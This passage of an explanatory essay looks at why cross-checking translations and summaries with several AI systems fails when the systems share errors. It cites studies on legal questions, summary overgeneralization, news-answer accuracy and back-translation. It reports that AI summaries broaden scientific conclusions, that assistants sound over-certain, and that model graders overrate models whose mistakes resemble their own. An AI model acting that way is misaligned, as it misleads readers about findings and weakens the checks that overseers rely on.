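A test on Colombian law shows how much this difference can matter. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The paper concludes that voting does not help. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong. Someone who looked up the law whenever any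 model disagreed could therefore have corrected those errors. That would have required running 15 models and looking up many answers, and three models would have revealed fewer of the errors.

In forecasting, models also tend to err in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. GPT-4o is an old model, and forecasting is very different from translation because the answer isn't available when the forecast is made.

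Correcting grammar is closer to a translator's work. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), combinations of models did no better than a single model trained for the task. Two models from different companies did well and badly on the same kinds of error, with a correlation of 0.95 across 54 types. All the models did poorly at choosing between words such as "big" and "large" based on context, which a translator has to do in almost every sentence.

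### Do summaries go wrong in one direction?

The three summaries in the vaccine example all made the report's conclusion broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested how common this is by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten models with the scientific texts they summarized. They counted a summary as too broad if it did any of these:

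- turned a finding about particular people into one about people in general
- changed a result from the past tense to the present
- turned a description into a recommendation

In one of their examples, researchers had reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by the model LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

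For the six newer models, the table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts were broader or narrower than the original when the researchers simply asked for a summary.

| Model | Broader than the original | Narrower than the original |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 |

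The errors in every newer model made conclusions broader, though some models made far more errors than others. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts overall, and Claude 2, an older model, narrowed conclusions slightly more often than it broadened them.

Not all of these changes are misleading. Peters and Chin-Yee counted "coffee did not cause extra heartbeats" and "coffee does not cause extra heartbeats" as different, but did not judge whether the broader claim was justified. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the pattern is still a problem for anyone who compares summaries. If LLaMA, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized independently, all three would do so on about ten abstracts in 100. If the other two overgeneralized whenever DeepSeek did, all three would do so on 29. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of DeepSeek, the range would be 5 to 14. Including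 one careful system helps considerably, but the user has to know which system is careful.

Instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's count of such conclusions rose from 48 to 61 and DeepSeek's from 29 to 67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 14 to 8. A cautious user who gives this instruction to several systems could therefore increase the errors they share. Setting the models to vary their wording as little as possible cut the odds by 76 percent, but many chatbots don't offer that setting.

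People exaggerate research too, but the human experts in this study did so less than the AI models. For 100 medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries that specialists wrote for other doctors. Press officers might have exaggerated more than the specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. If several companies train their models this way, that would explain why their models err in the same direction, but the study did not test this.

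Some qualifiers may disappear before anyone asks for a summary. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8 percent less common in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use. The timing doesn't prove that the models removed them. But if an author's software has deleted a "may" from an abstract, comparing summaries of that abstract won't restore it.

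### How European broadcasters tested news answers

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

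The four assistants differed most in how they used sources. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 24 percent, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15 percent each. Comparing Gemini with the others would expose many of these faults. For accuracy, all four had significant problems in 18 to 22 percent of answers. The results for individual questions suggest that their mistakes often coincided, though the similar rates alone don't prove it. Significant problems other than sourcing affected 47 percent of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If two assistants each had a 47 percent chance of failing on the earthquake question, both would fail 22 percent of the time even if their errors were otherwise independent.

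Many of the factual errors came from out-of-date information. Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. In the last days of May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, ChatGPT in Swedish and the other two in Dutch. Comparing the three answers would have shown only that they agreed. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death, so reading it carefully would have exposed the error.

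The answers also tended to sound too certain. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions individual broadcasters had added. A BBC journalist complained that Gemini offered an explanation when the accurate answer was that nobody knew. Peters and Chin-Yee found that summaries of science erred in the same direction.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result, because they want AI companies to give more attention to how AI assistants use news, and their own journalists rated the answers. They also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have led Gemini to credit broadcasters with claims they had not made. Still, the errors about the pope and the earthquake don't depend on the raters' opinions.

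In the BBC's own tests, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent in about six months. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), although companies had released newer models by then. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a different kind of test, which had better results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests don't contradict each other, because rejecting a well-known falsehood is easier than keeping every qualifier in a report.

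### Checks for people who cannot read the translation

A doctor who gives a patient translated instructions can read the original but not the translation, which is the opposite of the health official's problem. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, simulated this situation with emergency department discharge instructions. Physicians decided whether to show a machine translation to the patient, using either a quality estimate or a machine back-translation. A quality estimate is a score that software calculates from the original and the translation, without a human translation for comparison.

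The quality estimates helped the physicians judge when to rely on a translation. But the back-translations helped them find more of the errors that could harm a patient, including many that the estimates had missed. A back-translation may show a doctor that "every six hours" has become "every four hours," which a score can't do. Translation software has changed a great deal since 2023, so the study is weak evidence of how often today's systems make such errors, but scores still don't show which words changed.

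Machine back-translation has the same weaknesses as human back-translation. If one system translates in both directions, it may confuse the same two words each way, as the telephone interpreters in Aifang Ye's case could have done. Using another company's system to translate back reduces this risk, except where both systems confuse the same words.

*AskQE* (2025) describes a method that checks a translation using questions generated from the original. Suppose the doctor writes, "Take two tablets every six hours with food." The software generates questions about how many tablets the patient should take, how often, and with what. It answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a back-translation, and compares the answers. If the answer from the back-translation is "every four hours," the doctor knows that the translated dosing interval may be wrong.

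This is more useful than measuring how similar two sentences are, which is one of the methods *AskQE* compares with its own. Two long sentences can look almost identical even if one has "every six hours" and the other has "every four hours". But the method can only catch errors that its questions cover. If none of them is about food, it will miss the disappearance of "with food". And since the answers come from a back-translation, the method can't reveal an error that the back-translation has repaired.

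*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025), published a few months later, describes a method for finding statements that a model has made up. Software splits the model's answer into passages and then asks whether each one complies with a reference text. The reply must be "yes," "no" or "neutral." A doctor could apply the method to a back-translation, with her original as the reference. A "neutral" would then point to something the translation had added. To find omissions, she would have to reverse the check, splitting up her original and looking for each piece in the back-translation.

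A model that checks a translation can share the translator's mistakes. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A doctor who reads the two English versions herself avoids this problem, at least for short texts.

### How the systems compare with human interpreters

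Unlike the interpreters in Moser-Mercer's study, an AI system does not tire after half an hour, and it can go through every sentence of a thousand-page file. Tokyo's monitors could not interrupt too often, and Brislin's back-translations took days. An AI system also has no relatives at a rival embassy, and it won't soften a message for fear of the official who will hear it, as the Venetian ambassador's dragoman did in 1576.

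Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. An AI system that checks a similar system's translation may therefore let too many errors pass, even without a motive to do so.

At a summit, each side's interpreter has a reason to object to errors that hurt that side. AI systems lack this incentive because they don't represent opposing sides. The companies that make them compete for customers, but none of them gains or loses if its system overlooks an error in one buyer's contract.

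A buyer can imitate rivalry between interpreters by telling one system to look for errors that hurt the buyer and another to look for errors that hurt the seller. This makes the systems examine different clauses, and may uncover more errors than asking both whether the translation is accurate. But the instructions don't give either system knowledge it lacks, so the mistakes they share remain.

Sending a document to three companies also means trusting all three to keep it confidential. A delegation that left its own interpreter at home to avoid leaks would be unlikely to accept that risk, but it could run several downloadable models on its own computers instead.

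### What dependent checkers still catch

Systems that share some errors can still catch others, because some errors are close to random. For example, a system might misplace a zero once but get the figure right if it ran again, so comparing its output with a second system's, or even with a second run of its own, will probably reveal the mistake.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in an experiment where 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. When a model answered the same question repeatedly under the same conditions, its answers varied around its usual answer almost independently, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the models' usual answers were wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on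 extreme values. In one test, averaging all 15 models did not reduce their bias, although it would have made the bias almost four times smaller if their errors had been independent.

For a translation, this suggests that a few runs are enough to reveal most random errors, and that adding more systems soon stops helping. The health official's wrong figure was a random error. A tenth summary might still have left out the age limit, because that was a shared error.

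Disagreement between two AI translations is better evidence than agreement. If they conflict, at least one is wrong or the source is ambiguous. A match rules out only the errors that one system would make and the other would avoid, so both translations may still contain the same mistake. A user who stops checking because the translations match may end up less safe than one who has a single translation and distrusts it.

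### Full Fact's daily comparison

Full Fact, a British charity that checks public claims, regularly compares several chatbots' answers to questions, though not their translations. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the first ten weeks of this comparison, during which staff asked leading models the same questions every day. For the first report, people marked repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

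Asking a chatbot the same question every day reveals errors that appear only on some days. Some chatbots gave inconsistent answers, and one dropped a coherent answer it had given earlier. A person who asked only once could not have known whether the chatbot was answering well or badly that day.

The staff also found errors that several models shared. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several chatbots gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere, the same kind of fault as the missing age limit. Someone who compared only those chatbots would have seen them agree. Full Fact noticed the error because its staff had prepared their own answers beforehand and compared every chatbot's answers with those.

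Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But 22 questions are few enough for people to research properly. A company that needs software to translate thousands of pages can't prepare a correct version of each one to check the output against.

### Where a bilingual person still helps

A bilingual person can settle differences that the user can't. The health official could find "2.400" in the Portuguese by herself, but if one translation of a contract has "may" and another has "must," she can't tell which is right, and asking a third system only gives her another opinion. The dispute between Italy and Ethiopia over the Treaty of Wuchale was about a difference of this kind.

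Some of the passages on which all the systems agree also need checking, because any shared errors will be there. Suppose three translations of a 1,000-sentence report match in 940 sentences. A bilingual reader could check the other 60 and a random 100 of those that match. If 2 percent of the matching sentences contain a shared error, the sample has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one. Finding one would show the user that agreement isn't reliable for this kind of text, and the user could then have the rest checked. If only one matching sentence in 500 contains a shared error, the chance falls to about 18 percent, so for a treaty or a drug label the reader should check every sentence.

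Even when the translations match, it is worth having a bilingual person check conditions, exceptions, legal obligations, and statements of how certain something is, because the studies of summaries suggest that AI systems get these wrong in the same direction. If the text is for patients or witnesses, forms of address and tone are also worth checking, since two systems may make the same unsuitable choice.

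In a live conversation, a bilingual person can also act on what she hears. Software can show that two translations differ, but somebody has to decide whether the difference is worth interrupting a minister. She can also hear that a speaker was joking, or see that the other side looks startled, as everyone around the table did when Korchilov got one word wrong in 1990.
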